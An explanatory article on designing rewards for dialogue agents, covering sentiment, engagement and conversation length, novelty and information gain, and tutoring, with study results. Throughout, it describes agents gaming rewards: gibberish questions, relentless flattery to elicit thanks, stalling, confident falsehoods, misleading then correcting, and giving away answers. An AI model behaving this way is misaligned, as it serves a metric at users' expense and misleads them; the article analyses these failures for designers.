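| Sentiment | Positive emoji score of the user's reply | 2.47 | 15.40 (±1.49) |
| Questions | A question word or question mark from the agent | 2.29 | 14.71 (±1.63) |
| Words elicited | Words in the user's reply | 2.11 | 13.70 (±1.44) |
| Sentiment transition | Best moment later than worst | 2.02 | 13.60 (±1.63) |
| Conversation length | Number of turns | 2.20 | 13.57 (±1.84) |
| Manual votes | Users' up and down votes | 2.14 | 13.00 (±1.65) |
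| Laughter | "Ha" in the user's reply | 1.96 | 12.98 (±1.60) |
| Semantic similarity | Agent's message close in meaning to the user's | 1.93 | 12.43 (±1.75) |

Sentiment ranked first, and Jaques and colleagues conclude that emotional signals are important cues to a good conversation. The evidence for that ranking is weaker than the table suggests. If the ratings are treated as independent, sentiment's lead of 2.97 over semantic similarity exceeds the margin of error of about 2.3. Its lead over questions is only 0.69, with a margin of about 2.2, so the study doesn't establish which of those two is better.

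The agent rewarded for positive user sentiment drew more positive replies from people it had never met, but the agent rewarded for eliciting words did not elicit the most words. Laughter was the study's closest reward to one for excitement, since people who type "haha" are usually both pleased and emotionally aroused. The agent trained on laughter became extremely supportive and cheerful and scored well on empathy, but users almost never laughed, so it had few examples to learn from.

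### What happened without the KL penalty

Jaques and colleagues also trained agents on a weighted sum of seven rewards (all of those in the table except votes). Sentiment had a weight of 0.142 and questions had 0.157. An agent trained without the KL penalty asked a question every turn and always used all 30 tokens allowed. It answered "hey, what's up?" with a string of fragments that began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". The question reward was the only one of the seven that didn't depend on the user. Any message with a question word and a question mark earned it in full, whether or not the message made sense.

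People gave this agent a total of 11.91, while agents trained on the same sum with the KL penalty scored between 13.98 and 14.67. The agents trained with the penalty wrote ordinary sentences and became noticeably more polite and cheerful, telling users how glad and happy they were. The penalty kept their language plausible but didn't prevent relentless friendliness, which raised the reward while still being plausible language.

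### Higher rewards without better ratings

Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that the trained agents got better reactions from users than the model they started from, as measured by the rewards, but not higher quality ratings. They think this is because the rewards don't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

An appendix to *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reprints the 2019 totals alongside the starting model's total of 18.59. The sentiment agent, the best of the eight, had 15.40. The gap is larger than its margin of error, so training on sentiment seems to have made the agent worse, according to the people who talked to it.

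The 2020 study repeated the experiment with a larger log of about 45,000 exchanges, a different starting model and 80 new raters, who chatted for at least six turns. This time the researchers chose their rewards by checking which measures were higher for replies that users had voted up. The user's sentiment and laughter were both higher for those replies. The study also separated the user's sentiment from the agent's.

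| Agent | Total rating out of 35 | Positive reactions from users (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Rewarded for avoiding repetition | 15.48 | 0.05 |
| Rewarded for the user's sentiment | 14.40 | 0.05 |
| Rewarded for its own sentiment | 12.05 | 0.14 |

The agent rewarded for its own cheerfulness had the lowest rating of the eight single-reward agents but drew the most positive reactions. Users may well reply cheerfully to a very cheerful agent while finding the conversation tedious, and the agent's diversity score of 1.88 out of 7 is consistent with this. The agent rewarded for user sentiment came fourth by total rating. It had the highest quality score of these agents, 2.60, but this was only 0.02 above the next agent and slightly below the starting model's 2.65.

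Every trained agent in the 2020 study scored below the starting model, including the one trained to avoid repetition, so these results do not single out sentiment as a bad reward. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the log was too small, which led the agents to settle on a narrow range of sentences that had worked before. The models were also tiny by current standards (about 77 million parameters) and could use only five utterances of context, so the ratings are weak evidence of how a modern model would perform. The results do show that a measure of users' positive reactions can rise while the same users' opinion of the conversation falls.

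### Emotion rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems mostly replace the emoji classifier with a large language model that estimates the user's emotional state. In *RLVER* (2025), a language model plays a user with a consistent personality and also generates the emotion reward that the agent is trained to maximise. The paper reports that a medium-sized model trained this way, without human labels, matches leading proprietary models on the Sentient Benchmark, a test of emotional skill in conversation, and loses little general reasoning ability.

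The paper describes these rewards as verifiable. That is fair in a simulation, because the user has no emotion beyond the number the program produces, so the number can't be wrong. It is harder to verify whether real people would feel the emotions the simulator predicts.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Chat*, use sentiment less directly. Their model estimates the user's emotion from the dialogue, along with a sentiment score from 0 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). These estimates are fed into a separate reward model, which was trained to prefer replies from a dataset of human conversations to replies generated by a language model. In one of their examples, a hotel guest asks for a non-smoking room and says he can't handle the smell, and his estimated sentiment is 0.19. A reward equal to that score would penalise the agent for the guest's dislike of smoke, whereas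 a reward model that takes the whole exchange as input can learn to ignore that dislike.

Human evaluators rated the system 3.98 for satisfaction, against 3.65 for the best alternative, but rated it slightly below two of the alternatives on emotion. It is doubtful how much the sentiment estimate contributed, though it seems to have helped much more with predicting the user's next message than with scoring the agent. When Zhao and colleagues removed it from the reward model, BLEU-2, a measure of word overlap with the human replies, fell only from 11.65 to 11.04. Removing it from the part of the system that predicts the user's next message lowered BLEU-2 to 6.16.

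Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, trained agents for emotional support, where the user is often distressed and a cheerful reply can be the wrong one. Their reward is based on what the user still needs. Each simulated user starts with three numbers, for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, and the origin (0, 0, 0) means that all the needs have been met. After each reply, a judge model decides how far each number moves, and the reward is the resulting drop in distance:

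r = √(x² + y² + z²) before the reply − √(x² + y² + z²) after it

A user who starts at (6, 8, 0) is at a distance of 10 and needs emotional validation even more than analysis. A reply that lowers the affective need by 2 leaves a distance of 8.49 and earns a reward of 1.51, while one that lowers the cognitive need by 2 leaves 8.94 and earns 1.06. The reward measures progress during the turn, so a good reply to a miserable user can earn more than a mediocre reply to a contented one. A reward based on the remaining distance would have penalized the agent for the user's initial state, and it did worse in their tests.

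Training raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 15.7 to 58.2 on EMPA, the benchmark from which the researchers built their training environment, and an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 13.3 to 41.5. The same models gained between 1.3 and 4 points on two other tests of emotional understanding, which suggests that much of the improvement is specific to the kind of conversation and scoring used in training. Replacing the judge with either of two other language models changed the EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points, so it is unlikely that the agents were exploiting the quirks of one judge. But all three judges are language models, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues did not test whether people in distress would agree with them.

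### Expressed and felt sentiment

Expressed sentiment is the feeling a competent reader would attribute to the user from the text, so two identical transcripts express the same sentiment. It therefore passes the exact test, which requires cases that share an embedding to share a value, if the embedding preserves enough of the conversation.

An utterance embedding would not be enough to judge sentiment, since it leaves out the context. In an example from Shi and Yu, a caller answers "Yeah" when asked where he wants to leave from, and the classifier marks the reply as negative, though the word usually signals agreement. A transcript of a spoken conversation also leaves out the voice, but Shi and Yu's classifier improved only a little when it could use sound and interruptions as well as words. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, rose from 0.664 to 0.686.

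What a user feels is part of the situation, so it fails the test on every embedding of the text. For example, two users might have word-for-word identical conversations that both end with the user saying "Thanks, that's helpful." One is pleased, and the other has given up and wants to leave. Any reward function computed from the text gives both conversations the same score, and a better classifier can't fix this.

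A reward function arguably doesn't need to identify a user's feelings with certainty, because a proxy that is right on average would be good enough for most purposes. People infer each other's feelings from words and are usually about right. A reward function can score a message by the average feeling of users who write it in a given context, and an agent that raises this score should usually make people happier. The link between sentiment and up-votes in the 2020 study gives this some support.

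But as in the negotiation over hats, a reward function that is accurate on average can become inaccurate once an agent is trained on it. Suppose that 60% of users are pleased with an agent and all of them thank it, while 20% of the others thank it out of politeness. Then 68% of users thank the agent, and 88% of those are pleased. A reward function trained on that data would correctly treat thanks as good evidence that a user is pleased. Now suppose the agent learns to pay compliments. People tend to say thanks for a compliment, so 90% of the displeased users now thank it too, but the share of pleased users drops to 50% because the compliments are tiresome. The agent's reward goes up because 95% of users now thank it, though only 53% of those are pleased.

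### Politeness, irony and flattery

Politeness is the most serious of the familiar difficulties with rewarding user sentiment, because an agent can elicit it on purpose. When one of the agents in the 2019 study said it was glad to see the user and happy that they weren't alone, the user replied "oh thanks, that's very nice of you!" The user may have meant it, but convention requires some such answer to a kind remark, and the sentiment reward is the same either way. The agent rewarded for its own cheerfulness got warm reactions but poor ratings, as one would expect if users were just being polite. This isn't proof, since a rating of conversation quality doesn't directly measure feeling either.

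Irony is easier to handle. Readers can tell that someone who writes "Great, another form to fill in" is using a positive word to express annoyance. A classifier that gets this wrong has misclassified the expressed sentiment, so better training can help. Jaques and colleagues chose DeepMoji partly because it had done well on tests of irony and sarcasm. Some irony is only detectable from the conversation history. If a traveller asked for an aisle seat and responds to the booking with "Perfect, a window seat", the earlier request shows that the response is ironic. But if the traveller hates window seats and never said so, the irony can't be detected, because a delighted traveller could have written the same text.

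Flattery is a different problem because the user's pleasure may be real. An agent that tells users they are right, or that they'll be fine, can make them feel better, and they may sincerely say so. A reward based on what they say then measures their feelings well, which is enough if the designer only wants them to enjoy the conversation. But if the designer wants them to make a good decision about a loan or a lump under the skin, even a perfect measure of their feelings would reward flattery. Agents trained on users' votes have the same problem, known as sycophancy.

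## Conversation length and engagement

Length is the easiest conversational goal to write as a reward function, because it can be counted exactly and the rewards for separate turns add up to the goal itself. If the agent earns one point per turn, its undiscounted return is the number of turns. A designer can instead count the tokens in the user's replies, as Chen and colleagues did for SCOPE. Neither count requires interpreting the user's feelings. One point per turn works even on an embedding that discards the whole conversation, because the reward function only has to return 1 for every input.

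Discounting can change which policy ranks first, as it did for the ticket agent. Suppose one agent always gets 12 turns, while another gets 2 turns from half its users and 24 from the rest. The second averages more turns (13), but with γ = 0.9 its expected return is 5.6, compared with 7.2 for the first, because the late turns of a long conversation add very little to the return.

Average conversation length is also hard to measure. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) examined 531,044 conversations from one day on Chai, an app where chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Half the conversations lasted ten messages or fewer, but about one in a thousand ran past 5,000. The lengths of the long conversations roughly follow a power law with exponent −1.8, which would have an infinite mean if it continued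 without limit. To keep a few very long conversations from dominating the average, the researchers included only conversations of up to 100 messages.

### Turn penalties and turn bonuses

The 2017 movie-booking agent earned 15 points for a successful dialogue and lost one per turn. The maker of a companion chatbot might add a point per turn instead. If a user spends 12 turns getting two cinema tickets, the booking rule gives 15 − 12 = 3 and the companion rule gives 12. The table shows three other ways the conversation could have gone.

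| Conversation | Booking rule | Companion rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 turns, right tickets | 11 | 4 |
| 12 turns, right tickets | 3 | 12 |
| 4 turns, no tickets | −4 | 4 |
| 12 turns, no tickets | −12 | 12 |

The companion rule gives a failed 12-turn conversation a higher reward than a quick success. This would make no sense for a booking agent, but it is reasonable if the user came to chat about films rather than buy tickets.

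The size of a turn penalty matters as well as its sign. With a reward of 15 points for success and a penalty of 1 point per turn, an agent should give up if it thinks four more turns would give it a 20% chance of success, because continuing adds an expected 3 points and subtracts 4. A user trying to get the last flight home would probably want it to keep trying.

General-purpose assistants serve both users who want to keep talking and users who need a quick answer, so neither always rewarding length nor always penalizing it suits them. Someone who asks which snakes have a diamond pattern may be curious, or may be near a snake and need an answer quickly. If both people type the same words, a reward computed from the transcript can't distinguish them unless the agent asks why they want to know, which adds a turn.

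### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Length often stands in for engagement, retention or benefit, but each of these requires different data.

| Quantity | What it describes | What one has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Length | How long the conversation lasted | Turns, tokens or minutes in one transcript |
| Engagement | How interested the user was | Indirect signs, such as follow-up questions, ratings and requests for a different reply |
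| Retention | Whether the user came back | Visits by the same person over days or weeks |
| Benefit | Whether the user is better off than without the conversation | The user's life outside the chat, and a comparison group |

Length and retention can move in opposite directions. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that users of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot, had fewer sessions if their sessions were very long, and those with a great many sessions kept them shorter. This correlation doesn't show that shortening conversations would bring people back.

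A chatbot can hold longer conversations without getting higher ratings from users. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) compared six versions of a chatbot built for a competition on Amazon's Alexa. The version with the longest conversations averaged 37.5 turns, but users gave the highest score to one that averaged 30.3.

### Google's test with an animal expert

Google researchers lengthened conversations without rewarding length. In *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Cohen, Ryu and colleagues worked on the part of Google Assistant that talks about animals. Separate programs proposed facts, sounds, quizzes and questions, and a dialogue manager chose among them. A dozen raters held about 20,000 conversations with an earlier version and scored its utterances from −3 to 7, and these scores served as the rewards.

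In December 2021 and January 2022, the researchers randomly assigned users to one of eight new managers or to the existing one, which picked the best next utterance without planning ahead. The table shows how five of the new managers compared with the existing one. "Discrete" managers learned by comparing only the available utterances, while "continuous" ones compared all points in the embedding space.

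| Manager | γ | Length | Cooperative replies | Refusals | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, recurrent network | 0.95 | +30% | +8% | +112% | +32% | −18% |
| Discrete, transformer | 0.95 | +23% | −6.8% | +178% | +9.7% | +8.6% |
| Continuous, recurrent network | 0.9 | +14% | −5.8% | +54% | −20% | +1% |
| Continuous, transformer | 0.9 | +18% | −4% | +120% | +6.8% | −14% |
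| Trained end to end | 0.8 | −0.7% | −8% | +41% | −6% | +27% |

Google deployed the first of these. User refusals more than doubled, partly because the agent ended 20% more of its turns with a question, which gave users more chances to say no. The share of questions that got a cooperative answer also fell, by 9.5%. *Using reinforcement learning for dynamic planning in open-ended conversations* (Cohen and Boutilier, 2023) describes this as worthwhile risk-taking, since a user who turns down one animal will often talk about another. Explicit feedback supports this interpretation, as users said things like "thank you" more often and "shut up" less often, although such remarks were far rarer than other replies.

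The other managers' results show that longer conversations don't always come with better feedback. One manager lengthened conversations by 14% while positive feedback fell by a fifth, and another lengthened them by 23% while negative feedback rose. Google also chose its winner from eight candidates, so the winner's figures are probably partly due to luck.

Conversations may have got longer because, if most utterances earn positive scores, extra turns usually add to the return. An endless conversation in which every utterance scored 5 would have a return of 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100 at γ = 0.95 but 25 at γ = 0.8. The gains in length in the table do shrink as γ falls, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that the low γ made the end-to-end manager too cautious. However, the managers also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of γ. A designer who cares about the quality of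 turns but not their number could subtract a typical score from every reward.

Before the live test, raters had scored ten managers. The eventual winner had the lowest average (5.17) and the end-to-end manager had the highest (6.53). The ratings varied so much that this order may be mostly noise, but the researchers also think raters judge turn by turn and miss what a plan achieves later.

### Chai's rewards for continuing

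Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model for Chai Research that uses the recent conversation and a candidate reply to predict whether the user will send at least a set number of further messages (one or two in most of the tests). The chatbot drafts four replies, and the app sends the one with the highest score. Nobody has to label the training data by hand, because the labels come directly from where each user stopped.

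Small changes in the chance of a reply have large effects on conversation length. If a user answers each message with probability q, the agent sends 1/(1 − q) messages on average. Raising q from 0.90 to 0.92 increases that average from 10 to 12.5.

The researchers tested each of three reward models on a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared the results with those of the same chatbot without a reward model. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, one predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, and one predicted both.

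| Prediction rewarded | Length | Requests for another reply | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Rewarding accepted replies barely lengthened conversations but improved retention about twice as much as rewarding continuation did. This difference is probably real, since the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. The paper's abstract says that conversation length rose by up to 70% and that this led to over 30% more retention. However, the largest rise in length in its experiments is 54%, part of which came from switching to a different chatbot, and the group with 30% more retention had conversations only 17% longer.

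Labelling replies by whether the user continued also leaves out why they continued. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chats in which users had developed delusions. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. People who are already absorbed may flirt more and stay longer, but a reward model trained on logs like these would learn the correlation whatever its cause and score romantic replies higher.

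### Whether more use is good for users

Neither Google nor Chai measured whether users benefited. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI tried to in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. At the end, people who had used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people than those who had used it less, after adjusting for their scores at the start.

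But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show what would have happened without one. The preregistered questions in OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concern voices and kinds of conversation, not amounts of use. The paper reports less loneliness with voice than with text after adjusting for time spent. But the voices made people talk longer, and adjusting for something the treatment changes can distort the result. In a different abstract for the same experiment, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

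Studies that randomise exposure give better evidence about cause. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. After 21 days, there was no significant overall difference in social health between the groups.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported seeing more people in person. Mood and broader well-being didn't change detectably. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had gone back to asking friends and colleagues for help.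 More people dropped out of the one-day group (26% against 14%), but a reanalysis that adjusted for this gave similar results.

The effect in that trial was larger for people who had had their accounts longer, but no larger for people who normally spent more time with AI each day. If other studies find the same, minutes per day is a poor measure of harm as well as of benefit.

The evidence on companion apps is mostly observational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily engaged had lower well-being, mostly because they also spent less time with others in person. The second survey measured chatbot use and in-person contact at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How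 Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Increased chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single-question measure. On a broader measure of social connection, they found the reverse, that less connected people later turned to chatbots more.

AI companions seem to reduce loneliness in the short run. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session over a week. Loneliness also fell in the control group, but on most days it was lower after a chat. A chatbot may still help less than a person would. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion did.

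Together, the randomised studies suggest that average effects over a few weeks are small, in either direction. They provide little evidence about effects on vulnerable people or over years of use.

### Do people stay because they gain something?

Defenders of engagement rewards usually argue that nobody forces users to stay. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and come back, and this gets some support from the relief people report after chatting with AI companions. It would also be patronising to treat an hour of enjoyable conversation as a sign of a problem.

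When a user stays in a conversation, it only shows that continuing looked better to them than leaving. Suppose an answer is worth 10 points to a user and each turn reduces that value by 1. The user gains 9 points if the agent answers on the first turn, but only 4 if it spreads the same answer over six turns. The user still has good reason to stay for all six turns, so the slower agent earns six times the length reward even though it helped the user less.

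People can also want something more while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Those versions still left people sadder to say goodbye and more interested in future AI companionship, without measurably improving their emotional or social health.

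Conversation length is a reasonable guide to benefit when the user wants the conversation itself, as when practising Spanish or making up a story, and can tell how it's going and leave freely. It is a poor guide when the benefit comes at the end, as with a booking or a repair, because the agent can then raise its reward by stalling. It is also a poor guide when the harm occurs outside the chat, such as lost sleep or the neglect of a friend the user would otherwise have called.

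### Developers' statements and legal limits

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it does not judge ChatGPT's success by time spent, that it cares more about whether people do what they came to do, and that it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Stalling is less likely to raise retention than to lengthen conversations, since someone who had to press an agent for an answer has a reason not to return. But Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that people may keep returning to something they enjoy less than they used to.

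California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. A December 2025 draft of China's rules on humanlike chatbots proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a ban on services designed to replace social contact or make users dependent. Regulators can check the reminders by timing them. The ban would be harder to enforce because it concerns the designer's goal, which the reward function doesn't always show. A reward of one point per turn, for example, could equally be used to train a language tutor.

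## Information transfer

A language tutor should leave the learner knowing more, which a count of turns doesn't measure. But "information transfer" can mean several things, and they call for different rewards. Suppose a traveller asks which platform the 9:15 to Leeds leaves from, and the agent answers "Platform 2".

- The answer has novelty if nobody has said it earlier in the conversation.
- It is news if the traveller didn't already know it.
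- It produces belief if the traveller accepts it.
- It produces knowledge if the traveller accepts it, it is true, and the traveller understands it well enough to use it.

Understanding a platform number is trivial, but for a maths tutor understanding is most of the job.

### Novelty between successive turns

Chatbots in 2016 often fell into loops. In one simulated conversation from Li and colleagues, the two speakers keep telling each other "See you later". To discourage this, the researchers added a reward called information flow, which is the negative logarithm of the cosine similarity between the embeddings h₁ and h₂ of two successive turns by the same agent:

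r = −log cos(h₁, h₂)

The reward is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows without limit as the angle between them approaches 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees the cosine is negative and has no logarithm, so an implementation needs to set a minimum value for the cosine.

The example below uses invented two-number embeddings. The agent has just said "The museum opens at ten", which has the embedding (4, 3).

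| Agent's next turn | Embedding | Cosine | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The museum opens at ten." | (4, 3) | 1 | 0 |
| "Entry is free on Mondays." | (0, 5) | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| "Penguins can't fly." | (−5, 12) | 0.25 | 1.40 |

The remark about penguins gets nearly three times the reward of the useful fact about the museum. The formula doesn't include the user's message, so an agent trained on it alone does best by changing the subject every turn. The agent would also get very little reward for correcting itself. "Sorry, the museum opens at nine" might save the user an hour, but its wording is so close to the earlier turn's that its embedding is probably close too.

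### Coherence and ease of answering

Li and colleagues countered the incentive to wander with a coherence reward:

(1/Nₐ) log p(a | last two turns) + (1/N_q) log p′(q | a)

Here a is the agent's reply, q is the message it answers, and Nₐ and N_q are their lengths. The first term measures how likely the reply is in context, according to a model trained only to imitate dialogue. The second measures how well a model trained in the opposite direction can predict the message from the reply. "I don't know" can follow almost any question, so it may score well on the first term, but it scores badly on the second because it gives no clue to the question. The remark about penguins should score badly on both.

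The total reward gives coherence a weight of 0.5 and information flow a weight of 0.25. Choosing penguins over free entry therefore gains 0.25 × 0.89 = 0.22 from information flow, and the agent should stay on the subject if doing so raises coherence by more than 0.45, which is a small margin. But information flow has no upper limit. If another remark had a cosine of 0.001, its information flow reward would be 6.9, and the relevant reply would need to score 3.2 higher on coherence to make up the difference. Li and colleagues found that their agent sometimes moved to a less relevant topic, and they describe a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition. They also found longer loops, such as two speakers who keep asking each other's name and age, which cannot be detected by comparing each turn only with the one before.

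The remaining quarter of the weight goes to ease of answering. The researchers listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and rewarded the agent for turns that made those replies unlikely. This encourages the agent to give the other speaker something to respond to. The trained agent tended to end its turns with a question, which can earn this reward without telling the user anything.

Human judges compared the agent with the model it started from. They found the agent's single replies easier to answer in 52% of cases and harder in 23%, but about equally good overall (better in 40% of cases, worse in 36%). In five-turn simulated conversations, they preferred the agent's 72% of the time and the starting model's 12% of the time. The combined reward seems to have made conversations better, but the judges did not rate whether they were informative.

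### Novelty over the whole conversation

He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, compare each of the agent's sentences with everything it has said before and with the user's question. They treat a sentence as a measurement that reduces uncertainty along the direction of its embedding z. A matrix J records how thoroughly earlier sentences have covered each direction, and the gain from one more sentence is

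½ log₂(1 + w zᵀJ⁻¹z)

where the weight w depends on the cosine between sentence and question, and is zero if that cosine is zero or negative. Take a sentence with an embedding of length 1 and a weight of 1, and let J start as the identity matrix. The sentence gains 0.50 the first time, 0.29 if the agent repeats it, and 0.21 the third time. An irrelevant sentence gains nothing. This fixes both faults of information flow, since it discounts repetition however long ago the original was and gives no credit for penguins.

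The measure picked the conversation that people preferred in 84% of pairs from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot conversations, while six language models acting as judges scored between 72% and 82%. On another collection, Chatbot Arena, it scored 66%, about the same as the best judges. Adding up the similarities between responses and their context did worse than guessing. Padding responses with irrelevant or repeated text changed the score by only 0.03 and 0.11, while adding new relevant text raised it by 5.70.

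He and colleagues used the measure to evaluate existing conversations, so it has not been tested on an agent trained to exploit it. They prove that no sentence can lower the score, not even one that retracts an earlier claim. An agent trained on the score would therefore have a reason to keep adding relevant sentences indefinitely.

They also say the measure doesn't assess factual accuracy. It did score true responses above altered, false versions in 85% to 93% of cases under several settings. But the formula contains no facts, so the difference must come from where the embedding model places the sentences, and an agent under training might find falsehoods that score just as well.

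### Belief change in bits

News and belief depend on the listener. Entropy measures how uncertain the listener is. If the listener gives each possible answer i a probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the information gain from a message is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it.

If a traveller thinks four platforms are equally likely, the entropy of their beliefs is 2 bits. If the agent says "Platform 2" and the traveller is completely convinced, the entropy falls to 0 and the gain is 2 bits. The gain is zero for a traveller who has already read the departure board and is only checking, and for one who doesn't trust chatbots and ignores the answer. All three conversations can have the same text, so computing the gain requires a model of the listener.

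Even a perfect model of the listener's beliefs doesn't show whether those beliefs are true. Suppose the train leaves from platform 2, and a traveller who is told a specific platform gives that platform a probability of 0.85 and each other platform 0.05. The last column of the table shows a different measure, the change in log₂ of the probability that the traveller gives to the correct platform.

| Agent's answer | Probabilities for platforms 1–4 afterwards | Information gain | Gain for the correct answer |
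|---|---|---|---|
| "Platform 2" | 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.77 |
| "Platform 3" | 0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 | 1.15 | −2.32 |
| "Platform 2 or 3, I'm not sure which" | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The confident falsehood earns the same information gain as the confident truth, and more than the honest but vague answer. The agent can even lose reward by correcting a mistake. Suppose it now tells the misled traveller that the train leaves from platform 2 after all, and the traveller then gives platforms 2 and 3 a probability of 0.45 each. Entropy rises from 0.85 to 1.47 bits, so the agent's reward for the correction is −0.62 bits.

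Information gain favours honesty when the listener knows how reliable the agent is. If a traveller knows that an agent always names a wrong platform at random, they can only cross that platform off the list, which gains them 0.42 bits, compared with 2 bits from an agent they know to be honest. But the traveller would have to revise their estimate of the agent's reliability every time training changed it, and someone who asks about one train cannot judge how often the agent is wrong.

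The measure in the last column avoids the problem because a confident falsehood lowers it, but it requires an answer key.

### Agents rewarded for finding things out

The agent can also be the listener in a conversation. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play 20 Questions against a language model that knows the secret word. After each answer, the agent receives a reward proportional to the increase in the log probability that its own network assigns to the correct word. It also receives a reward for guessing the word and a penalty for each turn. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a success rate of 33.7%, compared with 24.4% when trained on the final outcome and 13.3% before reinforcement learning.

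The reward ignores falls in probability, and Auzina and colleagues found that this made training more stable. The same rule would be risky for an agent that informs a user. If a traveller's probability for the correct platform rises directly from 0.25 to 0.85, the agent earns 1.77 bits. If the agent first misleads the traveller, lowering the probability to 0.05, and then corrects this, the fall is not penalised and the recovery earns 4.09 bits. Counting falls as well as rises removes the incentive to mislead, since both routes then earn 1.77 bits.

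Two other systems use rewards that don't need the probability of a correct answer. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards a turn by how much the resulting feedback changes the agent's next action, compared with its action when that feedback is hidden. Misleading feedback can change the next action as much as accurate feedback, though the method also rewards the final outcome. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) counts the units of information that a question elicits from the user, up to a cap so that no single question dominates. With a cap of three, a question that elicits five relevant details gets the same reward as one that elicits three.

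These methods can measure the agent's beliefs because the program represents them as probabilities. A designer can't read a user's beliefs directly, so finding out what the user has learned requires a test or a model of the user.

### Testing the listener afterwards

The choice of test can change which tutor earns the higher reward. Suppose one tutor tells pupils how to solve 3x + 5 = 20, and another gets them to work it out. Suppose all of the first tutor's pupils can solve that equation afterwards but only 30% can solve a new one, while 80% of the second tutor's pupils can solve the original and 70% can solve the new one. The first tutor scores higher if the reward is for solving the original equation, and the second scores higher if it is for solving the new one. The designer should also subtract pupils' scores on a test taken before the lesson, so that the agent isn't rewarded for what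 they already knew.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and others in which training a tutor to get simulated students to solve the current problem made it give away more solutions. Stricter teaching standards lowered the students' immediate success rate.

Rewards based on real pupils' learning are slow and expensive to collect. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues examined, 10 measured learning in people, and only one tested whether it lasted or carried over to new material. One encouraging result comes from a five-month trial in high schools, in which a reinforcement learning algorithm set the difficulty of the next practice problem while a language model did the tutoring. These pupils did better in an unaided final exam than pupils who had the problems in a fixed order. The choice of problems may explain that result,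 so the trial is weak evidence about rewards for what a tutor says. In another study, a conversational tutor was more engaging than reading but produced no significant short-term advantage in learning.

### A simulated chess student

Many researchers train tutors with simulated students instead. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) starts from a bad move that a real player made on the chess site Lichess. The tutor explains what was wrong with the move, a simulated student reads the explanation and chooses again, and the chess program Stockfish measures how much better the new move is. That improvement is the main part of the tutor's reward.

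The simulator learned from the records of 100 players. Versions specialised to individual players predicted those players' actual moves 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted to imitate the same players. After reading an explanation, these versions found the correct move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4.

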